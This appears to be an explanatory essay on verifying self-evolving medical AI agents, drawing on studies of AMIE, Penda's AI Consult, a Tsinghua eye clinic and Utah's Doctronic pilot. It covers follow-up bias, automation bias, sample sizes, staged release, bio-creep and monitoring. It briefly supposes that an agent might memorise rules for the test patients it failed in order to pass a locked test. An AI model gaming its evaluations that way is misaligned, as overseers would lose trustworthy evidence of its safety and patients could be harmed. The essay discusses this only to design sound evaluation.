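Penda's callers reached only about 38.5% of patients in each group. Suppose 4.6% of the missed patients in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference of 0.3 percentage points would erase the AI's apparent advantage, because both groups would then have an overall rate of about 4.3%. Korom and colleagues treat these outcome data as exploratory for this reason.

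Patients who can't be reached for follow-up often differ from those who can. Someone who has died or is in intensive care won't answer the phone, and someone who has recovered may be too busy at work. The woman whose clot looked like asthma would probably be missed, since she was in another hospital a week after her visit. Penda's callers asked patients whether they had gone to another clinic or pharmacy. This is a good way to find such cases, but only among patients who answer.

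Researchers can call patients again, ask for a relative's phone number at the first visit, and search death registers and other hospitals' records. If too many patients are still missing, researchers can search much harder for a random sample of them. This gives a rough estimate for the whole missing group. If they traced 300 patients and 5% were not better, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.5% to 7.5%, which is far too wide to detect a difference of half a percentage point.

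Complete follow-up is easier in a small study. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. AMIE questioned each patient by text chat up to five days before the appointment and suggested possible diagnoses. Two patients then missed their appointments. The researchers checked their charts and found that both had later seen their own doctor and that missing the appointment had not harmed them. Without this check, a patient whom AMIE had wrongly reassured could have dropped out of the study unnoticed.

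### Judging the outcome without seeing the advice

A physician who knows that the agent diagnosed asthma may interpret an unclear scan differently from one who doesn't. Whoever judges the outcome should therefore see the scans, laboratory results and later notes, but not the agent's advice.

In the Boston study, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed each patient's records eight weeks after the appointment and decided on the most reasonable final diagnosis. Two of them then compared AMIE's suggestions with that diagnosis, first separately and then together where they disagreed. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses contained the final one, or something very close to it, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). Its first suggestion was right in 55 (56%).

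This procedure was careful, but the final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE. The clinic sent AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses to the patient's doctor or nurse practitioner before the appointment. In 57% of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had read this material, the clinician reported that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The clinician's diagnosis then went into the chart that the three internists read. If AMIE suggested a sinus infection, the doctor agreed, and the patient recovered without any tests, the chart would list a sinus infection and AMIE's suggestion would be counted as correct.

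A diagnostic test confirmed the diagnosis in 46 of the 98 cases. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in the other 52, which had no such test. Those cases may have been easier, or AMIE may have influenced the diagnosis that the team later used to score it. The study had no group of patients without AMIE, so it cannot separate these explanations. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that an untested diagnosis is a weaker standard.

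The team also asked physicians to compare AMIE's treatment plans with the clinic staff's, without telling them which were AMIE's. AMIE tended to list more diagnoses, so the team cut both lists to the same length and used a language model to put the plans into the same format. The physicians guessed the source of a plan correctly about 59% of the time, which was not clearly better than chance. They rated the plans similarly for safety and appropriateness, but rated the staff's plans higher for practicality and cost.

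Experts can still disagree when they are properly blinded. In the Penda study, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing that the study involved an AI tool, and two physicians independently rated about a quarter of the visits. Korom and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of visits on which two physicians agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was only 0.22 for judgments of whether the treatment contained a clinically meaningful error. The physicians found such errors in roughly half of all visits, so chance alone would produce about 50% agreement. A kappa of 0.22 means they actually agreed on about 61% of visits.

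Such ratings can still show a difference between two groups when averaged over thousands of visits. They are much less useful for teaching an agent about a single visit, because another physician might well have given the opposite verdict. For serious outcomes, it is better to have two physicians judge each case separately and a third settle disagreements. Keeping the original verdicts lets others see which cases were unclear.

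### Linking the outcome to a decision and a version

If a reviewer confirms that a patient died of a clot that the agent missed, the hospital needs to know four things to learn from the death: what information the agent had at the time, what it advised, whether the clinician followed the advice, and which version of the system gave it. For a self-evolving agent, the version must include the whole scaffold as well as the weights.

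The Boston study shows how easily results from different versions get mixed. After 50 conversations, AMIE had become slow, so the staff replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting only a minimal loss of performance. The 90% accuracy figure combines patients from both models. With about 50 patients per model, the study could easily have missed a large change. It would have needed about 200 per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%.

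Changing the underlying model can also change how much the scaffold helps. In the *Nature* study of AMIE, the specialised scaffold and training greatly improved results with an older Gemini model, but The Decoder reports that the advantage almost disappeared when the researchers moved the same setup to a newer one. A benefit is therefore verified only for the combination of model and scaffold that was tested.

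### Why a clinician's acceptance is not an outcome

Clinicians may accept wrong advice, especially if they are used to the system being right. Undue trust in automated advice is called automation bias. Acceptance is therefore an unreliable substitute for the patient's outcome. It is still a tempting one, because clinicians accept or reject advice within seconds and software can easily record their choice.

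The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, of whether errors in ChatGPT's suggestions impair physicians' diagnostic reasoning. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases and were free to consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

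These physicians had learned about AI and were free to ignore it, but neither was enough to protect them. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, suggests that long shifts and a diffused sense of responsibility may make the problem worse, and an exercise with written cases would not fully reproduce either. But the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so some of the gap between the groups may come from the correct advice helping that group. The trial can't show whether the other group would have done better without AI.

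An invented example shows what happens if an agent learns from acceptance. The agent advises on 1,000 patients and is wrong about 100 of them. Clinicians accept 95% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice:

| | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 855 | 60 | 915 |
| Rejected | 45 | 40 | 85 |

The agent would record 60 mistakes as successes. It would also record 45 pieces of good advice as failures, more than half of all the failures it records. If the clinicians later stopped checking carefully and accepted 90% of the wrong advice, the acceptance rate would rise from 91.5% to 94.5%. The agent would record this as an improvement, although 30 more patients would be receiving wrong care.

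Acceptance also depends on non-medical factors. The AI-Agent Augmented Tsinghua Eye Clinic (AI-TEC) began work at a Beijing hospital in November 2025, according to MDZ's *China puso a la inteligencia artificial al frente de una clínica oftalmológica*. According to Piacente's (2026) *China crea una clínica oftalmológica gestionada por inteligencia artificial*, one agent organises the patient's symptoms and history, another helps choose tests, a third supports the diagnosis, and a fourth stays in touch with the patient afterwards. Human doctors remain involved throughout.

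Staff used the system often at first, but use then fell. Nield (2026), in *China Just Let AI Run an Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened*, an account of the clinic's *Nature Medicine* paper, reports that after five months staff used it in only 41 of 1,113 examinations in a month (3.7%, though press accounts give 3.8%). The researchers then made the system faster and cut the number of clicks, and use rose to 259 of 1,126 examinations (23%) the following month. If an agent's usage rate had been the measure of its medical advice, this increase would have counted as a sixfold improvement in that advice.

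Penda managed the rollout mainly by tracking a measure close to acceptance, the share of visits that ended with a red light still showing. Early on, this share was between 35% and 40% both for clinicians who could see the lights and for those whose program ran without showing them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its clinicians and told each of them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among those who could see the lights and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

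A red light goes away when the clinician changes the notes enough to meet the program's criteria. Clinicians also began to trigger fewer red lights, which Korom and colleagues interpret as a sign that clinicians had learned from the tool to avoid mistakes. But part of what they learned may have been what to write. Penda's evidence is stronger than a count of red lights because physicians rated the notes independently, and they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Penda had to measure both the red lights and the physicians' ratings to know that, in this case, following the advice went along with better-rated care.

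Even so, the raters saw only the clinicians' notes. The largest improvement was a 32% reduction in history-taking errors. Because AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing details, some of that reduction could reflect fuller notes about the same conversation with the patient.

### How many patients a study needs

Serious harm is rare in most clinics, so even a large increase is hard to detect. Suppose 1% of patients suffer serious harm under normal care and 1.5% do when an agent advises the clinician. For two groups of equal size, the number of patients needed in each is approximately:

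$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates of harm. The value $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$ corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, meaning that if the groups do not really differ, the study has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference in either direction. The value $z_{\beta}=0.84$ gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation is then:

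$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0099 + 0.0148)}{0.005^2} \approx 7{,}700$$

The study needs about 15,400 patients in total, and it would still have a one-in-five chance of missing this 50% increase in serious harm. Halving the difference between the rates would roughly quadruple the number of patients needed, because the sample size formula divides by the square of that difference.

Penda had too few answered follow-up calls to reliably detect a true difference between 3.8% and 4.3%. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required about 24,400 answered calls in each group, but Penda had at most 7,919 in one group and 7,333 in the other. The result is compatible with a small benefit and with no benefit.

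Real studies need more patients than the basic formula suggests. Each row below changes one thing about the example of 1% against 1.5%:

| Complication | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| None | 7,700 |
| Reviewers miss 10% of harms and wrongly report harm in 1% of unharmed patients | 16,400 |
| Researchers reach only 38.5% of patients, as at Penda | 20,100 |
| Researchers assign whole clinicians to a group, with 400 patients each | 23,200 |
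| Clinicians use the agent for only 23% of patients, as at the eye clinic | 124,000 |

In the second row, false reports of harm make the difference look smaller. Nearly all patients are unharmed, so wrongly reporting harm in 1% of them produces as many false cases as true ones. Adding patients, as in the third row, solves only the shortage of numbers. If the missing patients differ from the rest, the result will be more precise but still wrong.

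The fourth row follows the design of Penda's study, which randomly assigned clinicians rather than patients so that nobody had to switch the tool on and off between visits. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so 400 of them provide less information than 400 unrelated patients. The required number of patients grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of patients per clinician and $\rho$ measures how similar their outcomes are. The table uses an invented $\rho$ of 0.005, and even this small value triples the number of patients required.

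The last row assumes that the agent increases harm only when clinicians use it, and that the researchers compare all patients in each group. Comparing only the patients for whom clinicians chose to use the agent could be misleading, because those might be the easy cases.

A narrower question can be more practical. In the invented clinic, 20 of every 1,000 breathless patients have a clot. To detect a rise in the share of missed clots from 25% to 50%, a study needs about 55 patients with clots in each group, which means about 2,750 breathless patients per group. This is far fewer than 7,700, but researchers have to find out which of them had a clot, including those the agent never sent for a scan.

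A study without any harm can also be misleading. If the true rate of serious harm is 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 patients is:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

If none of 300 patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients. In the Boston study, a physician watched all 100 conversations with AMIE and never had to stop one for safety reasons, so the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The physicians did step in with comments three times, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, which the patient might not have heard otherwise.

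The same rule gives a much lower limit for Penda, where safety reports revealed no case in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm. Dividing 3 by the 20,589 visits in the AI group gives about 1 in 6,900. But this limit would be valid only if staff had reported every harm, and they can report only harm they notice and suspect is related to Penda's care.

The number of patients required also limits how often a self-evolving agent can change if each version is to be verified. A clinic with 50 suitable patients a day would need about 310 days to enrol 15,400, and would then have to wait for the last outcomes. Penda's whole network, with more than 1,000 visits a day, could enrol that many in about 16 days, or 40 if its callers still reached only 38.5% of patients. If the agent updated itself every night, the study would measure an average over many versions. That average might show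 whether the learning process had helped overall, but a harmful rule added in the final week would hardly affect it.

### What the studies of AMIE, Penda and the eye clinic left out

AMIE's trial with actors in *Nature* had the strictest comparison. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) describes the trial's design, in which each actor went through the same three-visit scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with a primary care physician, in random order and without being told which was which. Specialists and the actors then rated both. Using the same actor and scenario for both removes almost all differences between patients. However, no treatment could fail, because the scenario fixed what the actor would report at the next visit. The Decoder reports that AMIE's developers call it "not ready for real-world translation".

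Google's newer work still has this limit. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), patient actors rated AMIE higher than physicians at assessing their condition (0.91 against 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1). The actors could judge whether a doctor listened, but they did not have the conditions they portrayed, so their ratings cannot verify that an assessment matched a real illness.

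| Study | What the researchers measured | What they left out | Did the system change itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE with actors | Ratings of conversations, diagnoses and plans | Any effect on a sick person | No self-change described |
| AMIE in Boston | Safety stops, satisfaction, ratings of plans, and agreement with the diagnosis at eight weeks | Whether patients did better than they would have without AMIE | No, but staff replaced the underlying model halfway |
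| AI Consult at Penda | Physicians' ratings of notes, safety reports, and how patients felt after eight days | Outcomes for the 61% nobody reached, and most later harm | No, but staff adjusted its prompts and thresholds in the first month |
| Tsinghua eye clinic | Accuracy on eye images and how often staff used the system | Patients' sight, for which the press accounts give no results | No, but researchers retrained and simplified it |

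Penda's staff adjusted the tool during a month set aside for changes, and the main comparison covered only the seven weeks that followed. This was a good approach because the results describe a tool that had mostly stopped changing.

Zhu and colleagues imagine a future self-evolving agent that learns from the outcomes of its own deployment. None of these four studies tests such an agent. They offer some evidence that fixed or human-maintained tools can support clinicians, but they can't show whether an agent stays safe as it rewrites itself.

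### Where automatic checks are enough

Developers of self-evolving systems often argue that automatic clinical checks can replace human labels, and for some tasks they can. A program can check whether a dose is within the permitted range or whether a patient is allergic to the prescribed drug. These checks only require applying a rule, which a physician would probably do more slowly and less reliably. When Penda's tool shows a red light because nobody has recorded the patient's vital signs, no one needs to wait for the patient's outcome to confirm that the alert is correct.

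Penda used such rules before it used language models, building decision trees into its record system to remind clinicians of guidelines for common conditions. Together with other improvement work, the decision trees raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But Korom and colleagues report that clinicians' history-taking, diagnosis and treatment still needed much improvement.

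Language models can check a wider range of decisions, and the Penda study allows a direct test of how well they do it. Physicians rated visits without seeing the program's final light, so their ratings can serve as a check on it:

| Final light for that part of the visit | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in ordering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
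| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The lights were informative for diagnosis and treatment, but physicians still found a diagnostic error in one in five visits with a green light and a treatment error in one in three. An agent that treated green as correct would therefore learn many mistakes. For ordering tests, the lights had no detectable relationship with the physicians' ratings. Disagreement among the physicians can't easily explain this, because they agreed slightly more about tests than about diagnosis or treatment. This is worrying because a missing test can keep every later mistake hidden.

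In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 also rated the visits. On history-taking, their scores were within one point of a physician's about 87% of the time, while two physicians were that close 78% of the time. This agreement is the best argument for automatic grading, but both models' ratings showed a larger benefit from AI Consult than the physicians' ratings did. The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% based on GPT-4.1's ratings, 19.1% based on o3's and 12.7% based on the physicians'.

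There are two plausible reasons. Physicians' ratings vary a lot, and random variation makes a real difference look smaller, so the models may have been closer to the truth. Or the models may have rated notes higher because another OpenAI model had helped to shape them. Only patients' outcomes could show which explanation is right, and there were too few follow-up calls for that. Until then, developers can use such models to screen every visit, but they should also have physicians rate a random sample and compare their ratings with the models'.

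The eye clinic's experience also supports keeping human labels. Its image-reading system did poorly after training on almost 27,000 images. It improved markedly after ophthalmologists supplied 1,426 high-quality images they had labelled themselves, reaching an AUC above 0.93. NDTV's *China Just Let AI Run An Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened* gives the same figures. But the older images were both lower in quality and less fully labelled, so the labels may explain only part of the improvement. Nield's account is also unclear about whether the new images replaced the old ones or were added to them. The result is good evidence that carefully prepared data can matter more than a large amount of data, but it is weaker evidence of how much the experts' judgement added.

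Later tests such as biopsies can correct both programs and experts about a diagnosis, but only outcomes can show whether treatment was worthwhile. The agent may correctly flag early glaucoma, a disease that slowly destroys the optic nerve, and an ophthalmologist may confirm it. Some of these patients would lose their sight without treatment, while others would die of old age before noticing any change and would have used daily eye drops for nothing. To learn which patients to treat, the clinic would have to compare the sight of similar treated and untreated patients over many years. The eye clinic's researchers found that feedback from clinicians was of little use if it arrived weeks late, and the most important feedback for this decision would take years to arrive.

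## How to test and release each update

A hospital can let a separate copy of a doctor agent learn every night and use a new version with patients only after it has passed a series of tests. Nobody appears to have put a self-evolving medical agent through a complete series of this kind. The series below combines stages that hospitals, software makers and trial researchers already use for other products.

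### Seven stages

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Who decides | What sends the update back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in isolation | A record of every change, and no connection to patient care | The developer | A change that nobody can trace, or one that breaks a protected safety rule |
| Frozen candidate | Identical weights, prompt, memory, tools and code in every test | The developer, with the hospital checking the copy | Any edit, which creates a new candidate |
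| Locked test set | No unacceptable loss overall or on any listed rare disease | A testing team independent of the developer | A loss beyond the agreed margin, or a dangerous new mistake |
| Shadow mode | Reliable operation on live records, and a physician's review of disagreements | The hospital's clinical safety committee | Missing data, or dangerous advice |
| Use with clinician confirmation | Clinicians catch the agent's mistakes, and follow-up finds no serious harm from its advice | The same committee | Serious harm, or clinicians accepting wrong advice |
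| Controlled comparison | Patients do at least as well as under current care | An independent board of physicians and statisticians | Worse outcomes, or too many patients lost to follow-up |
| Limited independent use | Good outcomes on a short list of tasks | The hospital, within the limits set by regulators | Harm, drift, or use outside the list |

An agent that searches the live web can behave differently from one test to the next even if its weights and scaffold are fixed, because web pages can change. Testers should therefore give it saved copies of the pages. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so testers should run each case several times and record the worst result as well as the average.

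The developer must finalise the locked test set before learning begins and never use it for learning. Zhu and colleagues recommend a collection of rare cases chosen for this purpose. Even a candidate that recognises a disease in all 30 test cases could still miss about 10% of patients with that disease, and covering 40 diseases at this level takes 1,200 cases. Testing each disease separately at the 5% level also gives about an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, so the testers should recheck any apparent loss in performance on additional cases.

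An update can correct 30 errors and make 30 new ones without changing the model's average score. A physician on the testing team should review the new errors because they may be more dangerous than the corrected ones, as when the updated model identifies 30 more rashes but misses 30 more blood clots.

In shadow mode, the candidate version runs on live cases without affecting care. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) places this "silent deployment" between development and real use. It can reveal practical faults that don't show up in a test set, such as laboratory results that arrive an hour late. But it is a weaker test for a doctor agent than for a risk model, because the agent can't question the patient or order its own tests. For example, if a patient has a clot that looks like asthma and nobody orders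 a scan, the agent has to assess her without one.

The hospital also has to decide in advance what happens if the agent flags a possible clot that the doctor missed. A physician should review such a case immediately. The researchers should count it separately, since the agent has affected the patient's care.

Once clinicians can see the advice, the hospital needs to measure how often they catch wrong advice, as well as how often they agree with the agent. Only the controlled comparison shows whether patients do better, and it can take thousands of patients in each group.

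### Staged release in Utah

Utah is using a staged release for a much narrower task, renewing existing prescriptions. An AI chatbot called Doctronic has handled renewals there since January 2026. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 eligible drugs, for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. According to a contract summary by Healthesystems, physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before pharmacies receive them, and for the next 1,000 patients after pharmacies receive them. The programme then moves to a monthly review.

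TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the chatbot proposed a renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. If these rates continued when physicians checked renewals only after they were issued, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would produce a renewal that a physician would have held back. The 91% figure measures physicians' agreement and does not show what happened to the patients.

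The pilot also caused a dispute over who should decide. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that none of the five AI specialists on the oversight board is a doctor, and that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board called for a halt. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) says that a physician was approving every renewal in the first phase and that the department looks forward to involving the licensing board more. The licensing board has a strong case for a say in the move to later phases, because whether a renewal can wait for a blood test is a medical question.

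Published accounts don't describe Doctronic as self-evolving, and the contract's way of counting patients would work badly for a self-evolving agent. If the agent changed after patient 240, physicians would check the new version on only ten patients before it moved to the next phase. Each substantial update should restart the count. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of a similar "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than the original received.

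### Small losses that add up

If a hospital accepts any update that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the current version, ten updates could lower accuracy from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. Some margin is still reasonable, because no test can prove that two versions are exactly equal, and a slightly less accurate version might be easier to use.

Drug researchers call this gradual loss bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In one simulation, a manufacturer repeatedly proposed versions that were 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other. By alternating between the two, the manufacturer could make the software worse on both. When the approval rule compared each proposal only with the latest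 approved version, sensitivity and specificity both fell from about 79% to 72% over 200 rounds, even though the rule approved only about nine changes.

Comparing every candidate with the original version limits the total loss. With a one-point margin, an original accuracy of 90% could fall only to 89%, apart from errors in the test itself. But this comparison doesn't protect later improvements. In another simulation, the software started at about 70%, improved, and then alternately got worse and better. The rule that compared candidates only with the original finished at about 75%, while rules that compared them with every approved version finished at 80%. A hospital should therefore compare every candidate with the original and with each version it has approved since.

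These comparisons work best when the patients stay much the same. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* found that its safeguards performed poorly when the ranking of the versions kept changing. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem, because the earlier guarantees assume that the data come from an unchanging source. A clinic that starts to receive sicker patients needs to run the old versions on the new patients too.

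### When the best score is luck

Bio-creep can happen even if every test score is exact. Another problem arises because scores are inexact and a developer picks the highest. If a candidate's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error of its score on 200 cases is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{200}} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

If 20 candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The top-scoring candidate therefore appears to be about 94% accurate when its true accuracy is 90%. Versions of the same agent tend to fail on the same patients, which reduces this overestimate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate is about two points instead of four. An agent that proposes a version every night would produce 20 candidates in less than three weeks.

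With repeated testing, the developer or the agent can also learn how to pass a particular test. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases. The starting model was already ideal, so every change made it worse. Using ordinary significance tests, the developer approved at least one worse model 75% of the time. By the end, the AUC appeared to have risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

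One remedy is for testers to tell the developer only whether a candidate update passed. If they reveal which patients it got wrong, a self-evolving agent could store a rule for each of them. The developer can still get detailed feedback from a separate set of practice cases.

Even pass-or-fail results reveal information that the developer can use to choose the next candidate update. Because each result can change which candidate is tested next, the possible sequences of results over 15 tests lead to 32,767 different tests. The simple Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate among all of them. This prevents most false approvals but also causes many good updates to be rejected.

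The same paper offers less wasteful corrections, which account for the similarity between candidates and carry the unused error allowance over to later tests after an approval. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 possible tests, the Bonferroni method approved an average of two changes, compared with 5.5 for the best new method. The final AUC was 0.75 with Bonferroni and 0.80 with the new method. The new method requires the developer to describe a series of updates in advance. A self-evolving agent may not follow such a plan closely, so it might gain less.

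### Fresh cases and old abilities

Testing the winning candidate on fresh cases removes the advantage it gained by luck, provided the developer doesn't choose again after seeing the result. But fresh cases may be easier or harder than the old ones. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, researchers at the FDA, separate these effects by running both versions on both test sets. Let $S(M \mid D)$ be the score of version $M$ on test set $D$, with 0 for the old version and test set and 1 for the new ones:

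$$\text{learning} = S(M_1 \mid D_1) - S(M_0 \mid D_1)$$

$$\text{potential} = S(M_0 \mid D_0) - S(M_0 \mid D_1)$$

Learning is how much higher the new version scores than the old version on the new cases. Potential is how much lower the old version scores on the new cases than on the earlier ones. The change in the reported score, from $S(M_0 \mid D_0)$ to $S(M_1 \mid D_1)$, equals learning minus potential.

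If the reported score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, testing the old version on the new cases shows how much of the gain came from the update. If the old version also scores 0.8, learning is zero and the new cases are easier. If it scores 0.6, the whole gain comes from the update. In one of the team's chest X-ray experiments, the highest score came when potential was lowest, which suggests that easier cases contributed more than the update did.

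Burgon and colleagues also measure retention, a weighted average of the new version's scores on all the earlier test sets. Recent sets count for more, since old ones may no longer represent the clinic's patients. A hospital should be careful with this weighting for rare diseases, because a disease that last appeared in a test set five years ago may still be just as dangerous.

A study of software that detects collapsed lungs shows why updates need testing on old cases as well as new ones. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, trained models at one of three US hospitals and then retrained them with 5,000 X-rays from another. Retraining raised the AUC at the new hospital by 0.075 on average, but reduced it at the original hospital by 0.176. In the worst case, the AUC at the original hospital fell from 0.878 to 0.610. Testing only at the new hospital would have made every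 update look like an improvement. The team used standard retraining, and mixing in old cases might have reduced the drop at the original hospital.

### Monitoring after release

No set of tests covers every patient, so monitoring has to continue after release, including while outcomes are still pending.

| Safeguard | What it can reveal or limit | What it can miss while outcomes are pending |
|---|---|---|
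| Monitoring patients and data | A new scanner, or sicker patients | A harmful rule when the patients haven't changed |
| Monitoring the agent's decisions | A sudden fall in scans or referrals | Errors that leave the totals unchanged, such as scanning the wrong patients |
| Repeating the locked test | Loss of an earlier ability | New diseases, and patients unlike those in the test |
| Clinicians' reports | Advice that looks wrong | Plausible mistakes, such as asthma treatment for a woman with a clot |
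| Version records | Which update introduced a known error | An error that nobody has noticed |
| Rollback | Further harm from a faulty update | Harm already done, and faults that the older version shares |
| Suspension of learning | Further unwanted changes | Errors in the version still in use |

Suppose the agent normally orders scans for 20% of breathless patients, and a faulty update reduces this to 17%. To keep false alarms rare, the clinic sets its alarm to go off when the rate differs from 20% by more than three standard errors. It then needs about 1,600 breathless patients for a 50% chance of an alarm. That takes 32 days if the clinic sees 50 such patients a day, but a small hospital that sees five a day would need 320 days. Davis and colleagues suggest that small organisations could pool their monitoring through existing networks for exchanging health records.

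An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. Davis and colleagues followed a model at Vanderbilt that predicts suicidal thoughts and attempts. The number of patients that staff would have to screen to find one true case jumped from a monthly median of 19 to 136 in February 2021, because the hospital had started to apply the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original patients, the number was still about 22, so automatically restoring an older version would not have helped.

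Clinicians may notice that a tool is failing before monitoring detects it, so they need to know when the tool has changed. Davis and colleagues give the example of a surgical risk calculator that displays a banner about recent updates and a request for users to report concerns. For an agent, a useful notice would describe the change in medical terms, such as "now recommends fewer scans for patients with asthma".

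A hospital can limit the harm from unnoticed errors by releasing an update to a few patients first. If each patient's outcome takes 90 days to observe and the hospital sees 50 patients a day, a full release exposes 4,500 patients before the first complete outcome is available. A release to 5% of them exposes 225, but rare harm is harder to detect in the smaller group.

### Rollback and suspension

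Rollback means returning to an earlier version. Rolling back an agent includes restoring its whole scaffold, so the hospital needs to keep a complete copy of each release. If the hospital rents its language model from a vendor, it can roll back only while the vendor still offers the old model.

Restoring the old version doesn't undo the effects of the new one. Staff may still need to call patients whom the faulty version wrongly reassured, and those patients' records may still contain its mistaken diagnoses. The version record should let staff find these patients and keep their unverified diagnoses out of future training.

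Zhu and colleagues propose a system that automatically pauses self-evolution when the agent's current cases differ too much from a fixed reference set. This protects against learning from unreliable feedback during a sudden change, but that is also when the agent may most need to learn. If a new respiratory disease arrives, the paused agent can't learn any rules about it, good or bad. A physician and a developer then have to decide whether to adapt the agent by hand, restrict its use, or withdraw it.

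Suspending an agent's learning should also be separate from suspending its use. If an agent has learned to reassure young, anxious patients without checking for clots, it will keep doing so after its learning stops. After serious harm or a failed test on a dangerous disease, the agent should not advise on the affected patients until someone has investigated.

### Systems that change during a trial

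Rosenthal and colleagues object to the whole approach of freezing a model, testing it and then releasing it. They argue that it works poorly for language models because users' habits, prompts and other software can change a system's behaviour even when its weights stay fixed. Testing one model in isolation will also become harder as hospitals run many models that interact.

Their alternative, dynamic deployment, treats the model, its users and its update procedure as one system. The system keeps learning during a clinical trial from signals such as readmissions, expert reviews and the time doctors spend on notes. Researchers monitor the results continuously and can compare patients with a control group. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, similarly argue for validating the updating system instead of each version. They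 point out that if a model changes after every patient, each version can be tested on only one new patient. They suggest recording each prediction before the model learns from that patient's result, which gives a running test on unseen patients.

The advantages of this approach are that it measures the system as patients encounter it and lets them benefit from known improvements before the next release. Rosenthal and colleagues add that adaptive trials have existed for more than 30 years. In early drug trials, for example, researchers use results from earlier patients to choose the dose for the next patient.

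The comparison with drug trials has an important weakness. The method of choosing a dose changes, but 10 milligrams of the drug is the same treatment on the last day as on the first, so results from early patients still apply to later ones. When a doctor agent rewrites its own rules, the treatment itself changes, and last month's results may be weak evidence about today's version.

Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the risks of continual learning might outweigh its benefits in high-risk applications and in fully autonomous systems. They expect more benefit in unstructured tasks such as writing notes. Their article proposes a framework but doesn't test it.

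A trial could combine the two approaches by treating each frozen release as a separate treatment. Researchers would add a new release once it passed the earlier tests, and assign fewer patients to releases that did badly. They could then link every patient's outcome to a known version. The agent could keep learning in isolation throughout the trial, but patients would still have to wait for each release.

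### The cost of waiting

Delaying an update can also harm patients. Jenkins and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of heart surgery. It quickly became outdated as surgical results improved, but the second version appeared about 13 years after the first. A model can even be out of date when it is released. If developers train it on five years of records in which a disease became steadily more common, its predictions fit the middle of that period.

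Such delays appear to be common. Wu and colleagues examined 416 FDA-authorised AI devices and found reports of retraining on new data for only six, and of any update for 101. Some retraining may have gone unreported, and the data end in July 2023.

The bio-creep simulations also showed that strict release rules can leave patients worse off. When a manufacturer kept retraining its software on more data, releasing every version immediately gave an average specificity of 92.8% over the whole period, compared with 85.8% under the strictest rule. Both finished at about 95%, so the difference came from the earlier rounds.

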